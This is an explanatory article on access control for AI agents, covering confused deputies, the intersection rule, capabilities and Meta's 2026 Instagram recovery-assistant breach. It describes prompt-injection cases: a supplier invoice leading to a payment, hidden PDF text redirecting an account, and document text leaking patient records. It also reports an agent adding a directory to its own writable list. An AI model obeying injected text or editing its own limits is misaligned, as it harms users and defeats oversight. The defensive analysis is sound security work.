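# Threat models for AI agents whose privileges differ from those of their users

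## How access control treats users, and what an agent changes

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines which people and programs may read, change or use which resources. It became a separate subject in the 1960s, when many people began to share one machine, and the designs of that period still shape the accounts on an office network. A person's account carries certain rights, and a program the person starts runs with them.

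AI agents fit this scheme badly. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out through a tool (such as a mail program, a database, or a command line), and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. An agent may have rights that the person giving it a task lacks. It also reads text written by strangers who have no account, and that text can change what it does next.

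Suppose an employee who has no right to make payments asks the company's agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how such a request can lead to a payment through a series of ordinary steps.

| Step | Who wanted it | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the inbox | The employee | The employee's, or that of the agent's own account |
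| The agent reads a supplier's message, which includes a request to pay | The employee wanted the message read; the supplier wrote the request | The same right to read |
| The agent hands the request to a second agent that deals with finance | The supplier | The main agent's right to give the finance agent work |
| The payment service makes the transfer | The supplier | That of the finance agent's credential, which the company issued |

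A credential is a key or token that proves who is calling. The payment service receives a valid one, so it pays. Every check succeeds, even though neither the employee nor the supplier had the right to make the payment.

### Threat models, principals and authority

A threat model states what a system protects, who or what might attack it, what those attackers can do, and which parts of the system the analyst trusts. The threat model in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) covers the human user, the main agent, its sub-agents, their tools and the permission infrastructure. It treats the infrastructure as trusted and every model as untrusted, and assumes an attacker may completely control a model's output. Surapani and colleagues make a milder assumption, that models are unreliable but not malicious, and hold that model output should inform a permission decision but never determine it. The harsher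 assumption is probably better for design, because a control that holds against a hijacked model also holds against an unreliable one. But the first goal in *Delegation Without Trust* is only that a hijacked agent cannot exceed what someone delegated to it. That goal is still met if an agent with the right to send mail forwards an inbox to a stranger.

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a system recognises and can limit. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls a principal "the unit of accountability". Authority is the set of actions a principal can bring about, directly or through other programs.

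The last four words of that definition matter for agents. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, three coding agents could bring about. One of them, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that denies the main agent ordinary use of the built-in file editor but leaves it the command line. In Plan mode it could bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode. Switching on Full Access mode in OpenAI's Codex added only two outcomes to the 597 already within reach. The larger change was in who had to take part, because the model could now bring about alone 279 outcomes that had needed a reviewer's consent. A permission mode's name is therefore a poor guide to which outcomes an agent can bring about and whose consent it needs.

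### The access matrix

The standard picture of who may do what comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. It is a table. Each row stands for a subject (Lampson's word is "domain", a context in which a program runs), each column stands for an object that needs protection, and each cell holds a set of rights. If A is the table, subject s may use right r on object o exactly when r is in the cell A[s, o]. For the invoice example, part of the table might look like this:

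| | Inbox | Payment service | Main agent | Finance agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee** | read, send | | call | |
| **Main agent** | read, send | | | call |
| **Finance agent** | | pay | | |

The employee's row has no "pay" in it. But subjects are also objects in Lampson's scheme, so a row can include the right to call another subject. The employee can call the main agent, which can call the finance agent, which has the right to "pay". No single cell shows this chain. The supplier has no row because it has no account, so the matrix also doesn't show that the supplier's text can influence what the agents do.

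Most cells in a real table are empty, so systems do not store the whole table. Some store each column with its object, as an access control list of the subjects that may use that object. Others store each row with its subject, as a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that grant access to particular objects.

Lampson also gave rules for changing the table, based on rights recorded in the table itself. A subject with the "owner" right over an object can add any right in that object's column. A subject that holds a right marked with a "copy flag" can pass that right on, and a subject with "control" over another can remove rights from the other's row.

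### Least privilege and complete mediation

The discussion below relies mainly on two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit damage from accidents and errors. It also reduces the number of programs an investigator has to examine when something goes wrong.

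Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder conclude from it that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also say designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority behind it may have changed.

Both principles are harder to apply when a program decides for itself how to do a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, but only the hosted service requires permission to disclose data. The least set of privileges is therefore not fixed until the agent chooses a plan, and that choice depends partly on what it finds as it works.

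The invoice payment was mediated at every step and passed each check. But the credential identified the finance agent as the source of the request, which came from a supplier.

### How an agent works, and why text can steer it

A language model by itself turns text into text, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains; it cannot open a file or remember yesterday's session. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does these things. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four elements: a loop, an interface to tools, management of the model's input, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification.

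In a typical turn of the loop, the harness assembles an input from the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. The model returns text, which may include a structured request to use a tool. The harness checks that request against its permission rules, runs the tool with a credential it holds, and appends the result to the next input. The model never needs to handle the credential, because the text it produces is enough to make the harness use it.

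In conventional software, the programmer fixes the control logic in code, and a customer's letter remains data however it is worded. An agent receives the letter and its instructions together in one stream. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it, and does not need access to the agent itself.

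Developers can make models less likely to obey injected text by marking outside text as data, or by training models to rank an operator's instructions above a web page's. Surapani and colleagues cover both methods in their review, so their claim that the model treats all text in its context as equally authoritative is a little too strong. But neither method brings the rate of successful attacks to zero, and an attacker can try again. If 2 per cent of attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 87 per cent. That risk might be acceptable when only the quality of a summary is at stake, but not when the agent can make payments.

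### What a user account takes for granted

Conventional accounts rest on four assumptions about the person behind them. None was ever wholly true, but agents strain all four at once.

Access control usually assumes that one accountable person stands behind each account. Saltzer and Schroeder define the user as the individual who assumes accountability for what a running program does, but they allowed for exceptions, such as a principal that only a whole committee can use. Companies have also long had service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. An agent spreads accountability further, because the employee wrote the request, the company chose the tools and the supplier wrote the sentence that influenced the agent's action. An industry survey that Surapani and colleagues cite found that only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all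 their environments. Such surveys are rough, but it is believable that many organisations cannot do this.

An employee's duties change slowly, and an administrator can write them down. An airline can therefore let its reservation staff make bookings without giving them the full passenger list. A general-purpose agent's duties change with each request, so the easiest approach is to give it access to everything that any request might need.

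Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, go further and argue that fixed permissions cannot work for agents even in principle. They prove that no general procedure can tell in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt an action outside its permission set, since such a procedure would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). The proof does not establish this conclusion, because the same limit applies to ordinary programs, and access control has never needed to predict what they will do. It refuses a forbidden action when the program attempts it. Their example of an agent with permission to read email is a better argument. The agent can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, and the permission set allows both.

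The example concerns the third assumption, that the person has intentions of their own. People fall for fraudulent letters too, but a clerk comes to work with purposes that last from one letter to the next, and an employer can train, question and dismiss a clerk who pays the wrong invoice. An agent's working intention forms during the task from the text given to the model, some of which may come from an adversary.

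The last assumption is that only an administrator changes the account's rights. This was never strictly the rule, since Lampson's owners could share their own files, but ordinary users could not give themselves new rights at will. Many agents can, because their own tools can change the files or settings that hold their limits. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) reports that an agent without permission to write in a user's home directory added the directory to its list of writable locations, then created the file the user had asked for.

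### Three ways to give an agent rights

A company can let the agent run as the employee who uses it. The agent works in the employee's session and can use all of the employee's rights for anything it does. This is ambient authority, in which a program's standing rights apply to all its actions, no matter who asked for them. The arrangement is simple and keeps the agent within the employee's own limits. But an agent that needs only one inbox for a task still gets every right in the employee's row of the access matrix, and the logs record its actions as the employee's, even those the employee never saw.

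Alternatively, the agent can have its own account. On Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for running agents, the agent works under a service role. Surapani and colleagues note that every call is attributable to that role, but the human sponsor does not appear in the record. Logs now distinguish the agent from the staff, but the agent's authority is still ambient. It also has to cover the needs of everyone the agent serves, so an employee may obtain through the agent what their own account does not permit. A program in this position is known as a confused deputy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that service accounts tend to have long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews.

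Under a limited delegation, the employee passes some authority to the agent for a task, and both remain identifiable. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets this out as a requirement: the system must validate each action against the agent's own identity and against the authority it received through delegation. Write a for the agent, u for the user and D for the grant, where D[o] lists the rights the user delegated over object o. The agent may then use right r on object o only if

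r ∈ A[a, o] ∩ A[u, o] ∩ D[o].

The first two terms make up the intersection rule, under which an agent may do only what both it and the requesting user may do. In the invoice case, this rule blocks a payment if the system applies it at the payment service, because the employee is not authorized to make payments. The rule does not stop the agent from forwarding the inbox to a stranger, because both the agent and the employee may send mail. The grant prevents this if it permits only reading the inbox.

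Limited delegation is the best of the three arrangements in theory, but it is the hardest to specify because someone has to turn the employee's English sentence into a grant. Common permission formats are coarse. A scope such as "send email" doesn't specify a recipient or a purpose. A model could translate the sentence into a precise grant, but as Surapani and colleagues point out, the component that needs limiting would then be setting its own limits.

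### The control surface

Saltzer and Schroeder ask a seemingly trivial question: is there any way that O'Hara could access file X? Answering it requires checking O'Hara's rights to the file, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. Lampson's earlier paper, *Dynamic protection structures*, framed the general problem as how to protect the information that specifies protection.

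For an agent, that information is spread over many places. The control surface is everything whose content determines what an agent may or will do. The parts below draw on the harness glossary in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) and the component list in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026).

| Part | What its content decides |
|---|---|
| Settings | Where the agent may write, who may send it messages, which networks it can reach |
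| Tool list and tool descriptions | Which actions exist, and what the model takes them to do |
| Permission rules | Which actions run at once, which wait for a person's approval, which fail |
| Instructions and skills (files of guidance for one kind of task) | How the model approaches the work |
| Memory | What the agent carries from one session to the next |
| Hooks (programs that run at fixed points, such as before a tool) and monitoring | What gets blocked, logged or reported |

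An agent acts on text, so its instructions and memory determine how it uses its rights, even though they grant none themselves. An attacker who can write to the agent's memory can therefore influence how it uses those rights without having its password. A conventional analysis would miss this because it would cover only settings and permission rules.

Hossain and Mahmud divide settings into three groups. Capability fields set what the agent can do, such as which tools it has. Scope fields set where it may act and who may reach it, and gate fields control enforcement. In their design, the agent may change only the capability fields. They acknowledge that an agent can get around this restriction, because enabling a command line is a capability change and an agent with a command line can rewrite the whole settings file. The O'Hara question has to cover that route as well.

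Older systems kept programs from changing their own limits by storing those limits out of reach. In Saltzer and Schroeder's simplest design, the table that limits each program's memory sits inside the supervisor, the privileged core of the system, where the limited programs cannot reach it. *ActPlane* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. An agent may write extra rules for itself, but the operating system's kernel enforces the rules it inherits, and the agent cannot weaken them. Many harnesses keep their rules in ordinary files instead. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* calls a file that no tool may write without the person's approval a "protected path", but this protection does not cover any file left off the list.

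### Five layers and two graphs

To keep track of everyone involved, Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers.

| Layer | Principal | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | The employee |
| 1 | Operator, the organisation that configures the agent | The company |
| 2 | Main agent ("orchestrator") | The agent that reads the inbox |
| 3 | Sub-agents | The finance agent |
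| 4 | Tool endpoints | The mailbox and the payment service |

An operator at layer 1 can forbid what a user at layer 0 requests, so the numbering is not a strict ranking. The supplier has no layer, and outsiders appear in the scheme only as content returned from layer 4.

The paper therefore uses two separate graphs. The delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom, from the employee and the company to the main agent and then to the finance agent. The provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can flow, such as from the supplier into the mailbox, then into the main agent's input, and then into the details of a transfer. Tool endpoints appear in both graphs because a mailbox, for example, is both something an agent needs permission to use and a channel through which text from strangers arrives. A sound decision about a tool call requires checking the delegation graph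 for what authority is available and the provenance graph for whether the content behind the call is entitled to invoke that authority.

An enforcement point is a component outside the model that checks each action against policy before allowing it. Its position limits the information it can use. A gateway in front of the payment service receives a valid token and an amount, but not the supplier's message. A guard inside the main agent's harness has the whole history, but a sub-agent that calls the service by another route bypasses the guard. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a deployment needs checks in several places.

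The provenance half is harder to build because once a model has read a message, nothing in its output reliably marks which later choices the message influenced. A cautious system therefore has to treat everything the model does afterwards as suspect. This stops the fraudulent transfer, but it may also stop a clerk's legitimate instruction to pay every invoice that matches an order, because those amounts and account numbers come from suppliers' messages too. The review criticises studies of such defences for almost always leaving out how often the defences refuse legitimate work.

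## Hardy's compiler and the confused deputy

The invoice payment went through because the checks covered only the agent's credential, not who had wanted the payment. Programmers encountered the same fault about half a century ago in a program that didn't use AI. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

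Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its license. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

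No access check failed, because the request came from the compiler, which had permission to write to that file even though the customer didn't.

### Two sources of authority

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the license.

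Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It received a customer's rights when the customer ran it, and the license gave it rights over SYSX. It needed the license to write statistics and the customer's rights to write debugging output, but it "had no way of expressing these intents". The operating system opened a file if either source allowed it, so both sets of rights applied to every request.

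Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities a request relied on. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and programs had kinds of authority other than access to files.

Hardy preferred capabilities as the solution because a capability both identifies an object and grants access to it. The compiler would hold a capability for (SYSX)STAT and for nothing else in the directory. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging output file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass, and so couldn't ask the compiler to write there.

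Unix systems can do something similar with file descriptors, the numbers a program uses to refer to its open files. In UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has no right to the billing file, it can't open that file or pass the compiler a descriptor for it.

### The condition for agents, and the intersection rule

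Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the fault as a condition on permissions. R is a set of pairs, and (x, y) is in R if x has permission to access or influence y. When an agent's action accesses some target, it acts as a confused deputy if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. In their example, an employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee may not open the salary database, but the agent may, because it also does administrative work. The matrix below adds two more resources to the example.

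| | Salary database | Staff directory | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee** | | read | send |
| **Agent** | read | read | send |
| **Agent working for the employee, under the intersection rule** | | read | send |

The condition holds only for the salary database. The bottom row contains only the rights that appear in both rows above it, so the salary query now fails. Tymshare's system instead allowed a request if either the customer or the compiler had the necessary right.

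Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a demonstration of the rule, in which agents can reduce a user's access but never expand it. The agent's own row matters too. WorkOS, a software vendor, gives the example of an engineer with full access to live systems who uses an assistant for routine cleanup. If only the engineer's rights limit the assistant, a misread instruction could delete live data, which a narrower row for the assistant prevents.

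The rule also has to run outside the model. *Agentic AI*, by the security company Quarkslab, describes a mock medical assistant the company built, whose lookup tool accepted any patient number the model supplied. A logged-in patient could ask for someone else's history and get it. When the researchers told the model to serve only the logged-in patient, the plain request stopped working, but text in a document could still make the assistant reveal another patient's record. They then made the tool compare the requested number with the logged-in user's, and the document attack failed even with the original, weaker instructions to the model.

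### What the condition leaves out

Hardy's story shows a problem with the formal condition, which holds even when the compiler works as intended. Whenever a customer ran the compiler normally, it wrote to (SYSX)STAT. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler had a license for this purpose.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which also requires the program to act as a consequence of the user's request. That doesn't separate the two cases either, because the compiler wrote its statistics as a consequence of the customer's request too. The cases differ in who chose the file, since Tymshare's staff chose (SYSX)STAT and the customer chose (SYSX)BILL. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, is closer to Hardy in describing the fault as a confusion between the authority to act and the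 choice of what to act on.

The intersection rule has the same problem. If the operating system applied it to everything the compiler did, the compiler could no longer write statistics unless customers also had the right to write to (SYSX)STAT, which would let them corrupt it. Hardy warns that any solution without capabilities must protect this file as well.

Agents have many duties of this kind. They may need to keep a log that users cannot edit, and an account-recovery assistant must change accounts that the person asking cannot yet log in to. So most deployments will need exceptions to the intersection rule. Each exception lets the agent act on its own authority for someone who lacks it, so a threat model should list every exception and what replaces the missing check.

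### When the user has the right

Suppose the employee in the matrix asks the agent to summarise a document from outside the company, and the document contains an instruction to mail the staff directory to a stranger. The bottom row contains both rights needed to do this, so the rule permits the leak.

Nik Kale, an engineer who works on agent security standards, describes a worse case in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. A user asks for a summary of a PDF, and hidden text in the file leads the agent to change a customer's email address to one the attacker controls and then trigger a password reset. Every credential is narrow and short-lived, and the record of who delegated what is intact, but nobody asked for either action.

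Siu and colleagues define a separate condition for this, which they call indirect prompt injection. An action meets it if an instruction from an unauthenticated source led to the action and the action does not serve the user's task. A recipe website that gives an oven temperature is an unauthenticated source, but following its instruction serves a user who asked for help with the recipe, so the action does not meet the condition. Neither part of the condition involves permissions, whereas the condition for the salary query involves only permissions.

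An authority gap is a failure in which the agent uses a right that the requesting user lacks. In misdirection, the user has the right, but the agent uses it for a purpose that came from someone else's text.

| | Authority gap | Misdirection |
|---|---|---|
| Could the user do it directly? | No | Yes |
| Who wanted it done? | The user or a stranger | A stranger |
| Does the intersection rule stop it? | Yes | No |
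| What must a defence establish? | Whom the agent is working for, and what that person may do | Where the instruction came from, and whether the action serves the task |

A supplier's text triggered the invoice payment, but it was still an authority gap because the employee had no right to make payments. If a finance manager with that right had asked for the same summary, the transfer would have been misdirection, and the intersection rule would have allowed it.

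Surapani and colleagues call prompt injection a form of confused deputy too. That is fair, since the stranger lacks the user's rights and the agent uses them on the stranger's behalf. It also suggests a stronger rule, which would take the stranger's rights into account as well. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends a proposal of this kind: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If W is the set of parties whose text the model has read, then agent a, working for user u, may use right r on object o only if

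r ∈ A[a, o] ∩ A[u, o] ∩ A[w, o] for every w in W,

where A is the access matrix. This stops the leak of the staff directory, because a stranger has no right to read it. It also stops the agent from looking up a colleague's extension in order to answer a stranger's perfectly ordinary question.

Kale instead proposes checking each operation's purpose. Software outside the model signs a record of the user's request and the operation that request calls for, and each tool refuses any operation that doesn't match. This should work well for a request such as "change my address", where someone can name the operation in advance. It is much less useful for "deal with my inbox", because a signature can prove what the user typed but not which actions follow from it.

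*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a layer of system software beneath agents, treats the two problems separately. It allows an action only if both the configured authority and the calling process's own permissions cover it, and it separately checks whether the information involved may flow to its destination. An analyst should also assess the two separately, since passing one check is little evidence of passing the other.

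### How an agent differs from the compiler

Hardy's compiler did the same thing every time it received the same input, so Tymshare could reproduce the fault and test a repair. An agent's choices are probabilistic and depend heavily on wording. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests in which text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the action in 19 per cent of trials on average, and twelve cheaper models in 60 per cent. One model, GLM-4.7, attempted it in 28 per cent of trials when the demand was crude and in 100 per cent with the more plausible framing. The tests took place in a sandbox and used one author's set of attacks, so the rates will not carry over exactly to real deployments. But they show why a model's refusal in testing is weak evidence that it will refuse a reworded attack.

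The compiler's problem arose with only two sources of authority. An agent may have more, combining rights from its user, the company that runs it and the services it connects to. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) says that teams consistently fail to establish whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's delegated rights or some mix. The difficulty grows when agents pass tasks to one another. Siu and colleagues limit their framework to one agent serving one user, while Tallam extends the intersection to every member of a delegation chain.

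The hostile request also arrives differently. Tymshare's customer entered the billing file's name where a file name belonged, and the compiler never used the contents of the customer's program or data to decide which files to open. An agent, by contrast, finds the request in a letter or web page that it has a legitimate reason to read.

David C compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that, unlike the classical flaw, this one may never be completely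 fixable.

David C is probably right about the model, but his conclusion is too gloomy for cases where the agent's authority differs from the user's. After the repair, Quarkslab's model was as easy to confuse as before, but the tool refused to release another patient's record. Misdirection remains a hard problem. David C's practical advice fits this, since he wants designers to concentrate on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what a confused model can do.

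### How far capabilities carry over

Agent developers often use "capability" to mean a tool that an agent has, which differs from Hardy's meaning. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of the agent-building toolkits LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. For example, an agent with a refund tool gets its authority from the company, but the model chooses the amount and the destination. This separates the right to act from the choice of object, whereas Hardy wanted capabilities to join them.

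*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) comes closer. A policy engine outside the model checks each proposed tool call and, for each one it approves, issues a signed token for one kind of action on one resource. In the paper's sample banking policy, a payment token expires after 30 seconds and covers a single payment. But that policy defines the resource as the account's transfers in general, so a hijacked model could still use the token to pay the attacker. The token also records a purpose, but the model itself declares that purpose.

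They therefore add a check on where important values came from. The recipient of a payment must appear in the user's request or in a data field that the policy marks as trusted. If the recipient appears only in a stranger's text, the engine refuses the payment. They test the whole system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of agent tasks with planted attacks.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in success on tasks without attacks |
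|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to produce a misleading answer, which no check on tools can catch. The rest used values that the policy did not restrict or data fields that it left unlabeled. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, so its zeros are probably partly due to the model's own resistance. The figures also come from single runs. Even so, the reduction is large, and the loss in ordinary work is tolerable for an agent that handles money.

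AgentCap assumes that the agent can reach its tools only through this check. Hardy would have been wary of this assumption, since he thought systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. A coding agent with a command line, like OpenCode in its Plan mode, may be able to reach the same files without going through the check.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds the limits into a programming language. The agent writes short programs in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that uses a capability the agent was not given. Secret documents come in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no capabilities of their own, so the agent's code can process a contract but cannot send its text anywhere. The design stops hostile text from causing actions outside the agent's capabilities, but doesn't try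 to stop it from influencing the agent. A sentence planted in a contract could still distort the summary that the agent has permission to write.

Surapani and colleagues argue that strict use of capabilities would prevent untrusted text from borrowing unrelated authority, though none of the agent frameworks they reviewed enforces this from end to end. For example, an agent that holds only a capability to read one inbox cannot send mail, whatever the messages contain. But an agent that answers mail needs both to read and to send, so neither authority is unrelated to its task, and the model decides when to use each capability after it has read what strangers wrote. In Hardy's compiler, by contrast, the code fixed which capability went with which kind of output.

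CaMeL, one of the designs in their review, restores some of this fixed structure. It works out the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, and a separate interpreter carries them out, so text that the agent reads later cannot change the sequence. This suits tasks that a user can specify in advance. It is harder to apply to "pay every invoice that matches an order", because the user doesn't know the account numbers and so cannot hand over a capability for each one. The company could keep a register of approved supplier accounts and give the agent capabilities only for those. An invoice could then determine which of these accounts is paid, but could not add a new one. A forged invoice might still cause a payment that nobody owed, but the money would go to an approved supplier.

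## Meta's account recovery assistant: an agent with more authority than the person asking

An account-recovery assistant has to break the intersection rule, because the people it serves cannot log in to the accounts they want changed. Meta ran one for Instagram, and in spring 2026 attackers used it to reset the passwords on other people's accounts.

The fullest official account is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska. The tool, High Touch Support, used AI to help people who had lost access to Instagram, and could email them a password reset link on request. It should have sent the link only to an address already on the account, but it accepted any address the person supplied. A stranger could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity at login,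 such as a code from the owner's phone.

Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. In an email to users, *Notice of security incident* (2026), the company dated the possible break-ins to between 17 April and 31 May and warned that attackers might also have reached linked Facebook and Threads accounts. Attackers may have known of the flaw earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relays a report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March.

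### Accounts affected and accounts taken over

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225. In the Nebraska letter, Meta said it had counted users whose passwords the tool had reset, who had no 2FA, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. It called this count an upper bound because some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. Some coverage, such as this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, nevertheless treated 20,225 as the number of compromised accounts.

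A few days later, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gave a larger number, citing internal Meta documents.

| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 34,000 | Accounts affected in some way | Internal documents |
| 20,225 | People whose accounts attackers probably entered (an upper bound) | Filing in Maine |
| About 20,000 | Accounts breached | Internal documents |
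| More than 3,500 | Accounts whose user names the attackers took and changed | Internal documents |

The 34,000 is a wider count and does not revise Meta's filing with Maine, since the internal figure for breached accounts matches the one in the filing. Isaac and Tan do not explain the other 14,000 or so, but many were probably accounts where the password reset worked and 2FA then kept the attacker out. A changed user name is good evidence of a takeover, so the number of takeovers is probably between 3,500 and 20,225.

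Early reports disagreed about whether 2FA protected accounts. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) suggested that the assistant had bypassed it in some cases. Engadget later corrected its story to say that attackers could trigger resets on accounts with 2FA but could not take them over. The attackers said the same, according to Krebs on Security (2026). 2FA worked because Instagram checked the second factor at login, after the reset. It would have failed if the assistant had also been able to remove the second factor.

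Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Isaac and Tan's documents show that Meta decided to pause only one experiment with password recovery by chat and leave the rest of its AI products running.

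### Two explanations of the failure

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story of attackers who asked a chatbot to change the email address on someone else's account. In the video that Krebs on Security describes, the chatbot linked the new address and sent a one-time code to that address, which was enough to reset the password. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in "a separate code path" for leaving the address unchecked.

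If the reporters are right, the model's judgement was the only safeguard against a stranger gaining access to the account, and one might try to train the model to scrutinize requests more closely. If Meta is right, ordinary software, not the model, was supposed to check ownership by comparing two addresses, and it failed to make the comparison.

Meta's account of how the attack worked is probably more accurate, since Meta can read the code and was writing to a regulator. It also explains why the attack needed so little persuasion. But it's a poor defence of the design, because the tool "worked as intended" only if the tool is taken to exclude the check needed to make it safe to offer to strangers.

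Under either explanation, the check belongs in the software that issues reset links, where it covers every request, whether from a chat, a form or a button. Telegram users claimed that Meta's first fix only removed a support button, according to Android Authority. Nobody has confirmed this, but such a fix would have hidden one route to the fault and left the fault in place. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* adds that users were still reporting lost accounts the day after Meta declared the problem solved.

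Experts quoted in Reuters' *High-profile Instagram AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* classed the attack as prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified, and he is right on the definition used here, because the attacker was the requester and asked openly rather than hiding an instruction in a document. A genuine owner might have made the same request in the same words, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would have found nothing. The problem was an authority gap, which Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift described to Reuters: "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls."

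The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) is more pessimistic in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*. He expects that Meta has blocked this tactic, but argues that many others exist, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. His argument seems right for any decision the model makes. It is less convincing once the address check works, because even an attacker who fools the model can then only make it send a link to the account owner's mailbox. Quarkslab repaired its mock medical assistant in much the same way.

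### What evidence should release the authority

The address check is enough for someone who has forgotten a password but can still read their email, but it turns away an owner who has also lost access to the mailbox. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that lists relinking a lost email address among the tasks Meta wanted the assistant to handle. If so, the assistant needed a legitimate way to attach a new address, and Schneier's objection is stronger in that case.

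The intersection rule cannot decide this case because it depends on the requester's row in the access matrix, and the requester hasn't yet been identified. If the system treats every requester as a stranger, the row is empty and even the owner is refused, but if it accepts any claim to be the owner, the row contains every right over the account and a thief can get in too.

The agent therefore has to hold authority that the requester has not shown any right to, and the design has to state what releases it. Write e for the evidence the requester offers. Agent a may then use right r on account o only if

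r ∈ A[a, o] and V(r, o, e) = true,

where V is a program outside the model that tests the evidence against records the system held before the conversation began. The conversation can collect evidence, but nothing typed in it can change V or those records. Because V depends on r, a designer can demand more before attaching a new address than before resending a link to the old one.

Kinds of evidence differ a great deal in what they prove.

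| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A statement in the chat | Nothing about ownership | Anyone can type it |
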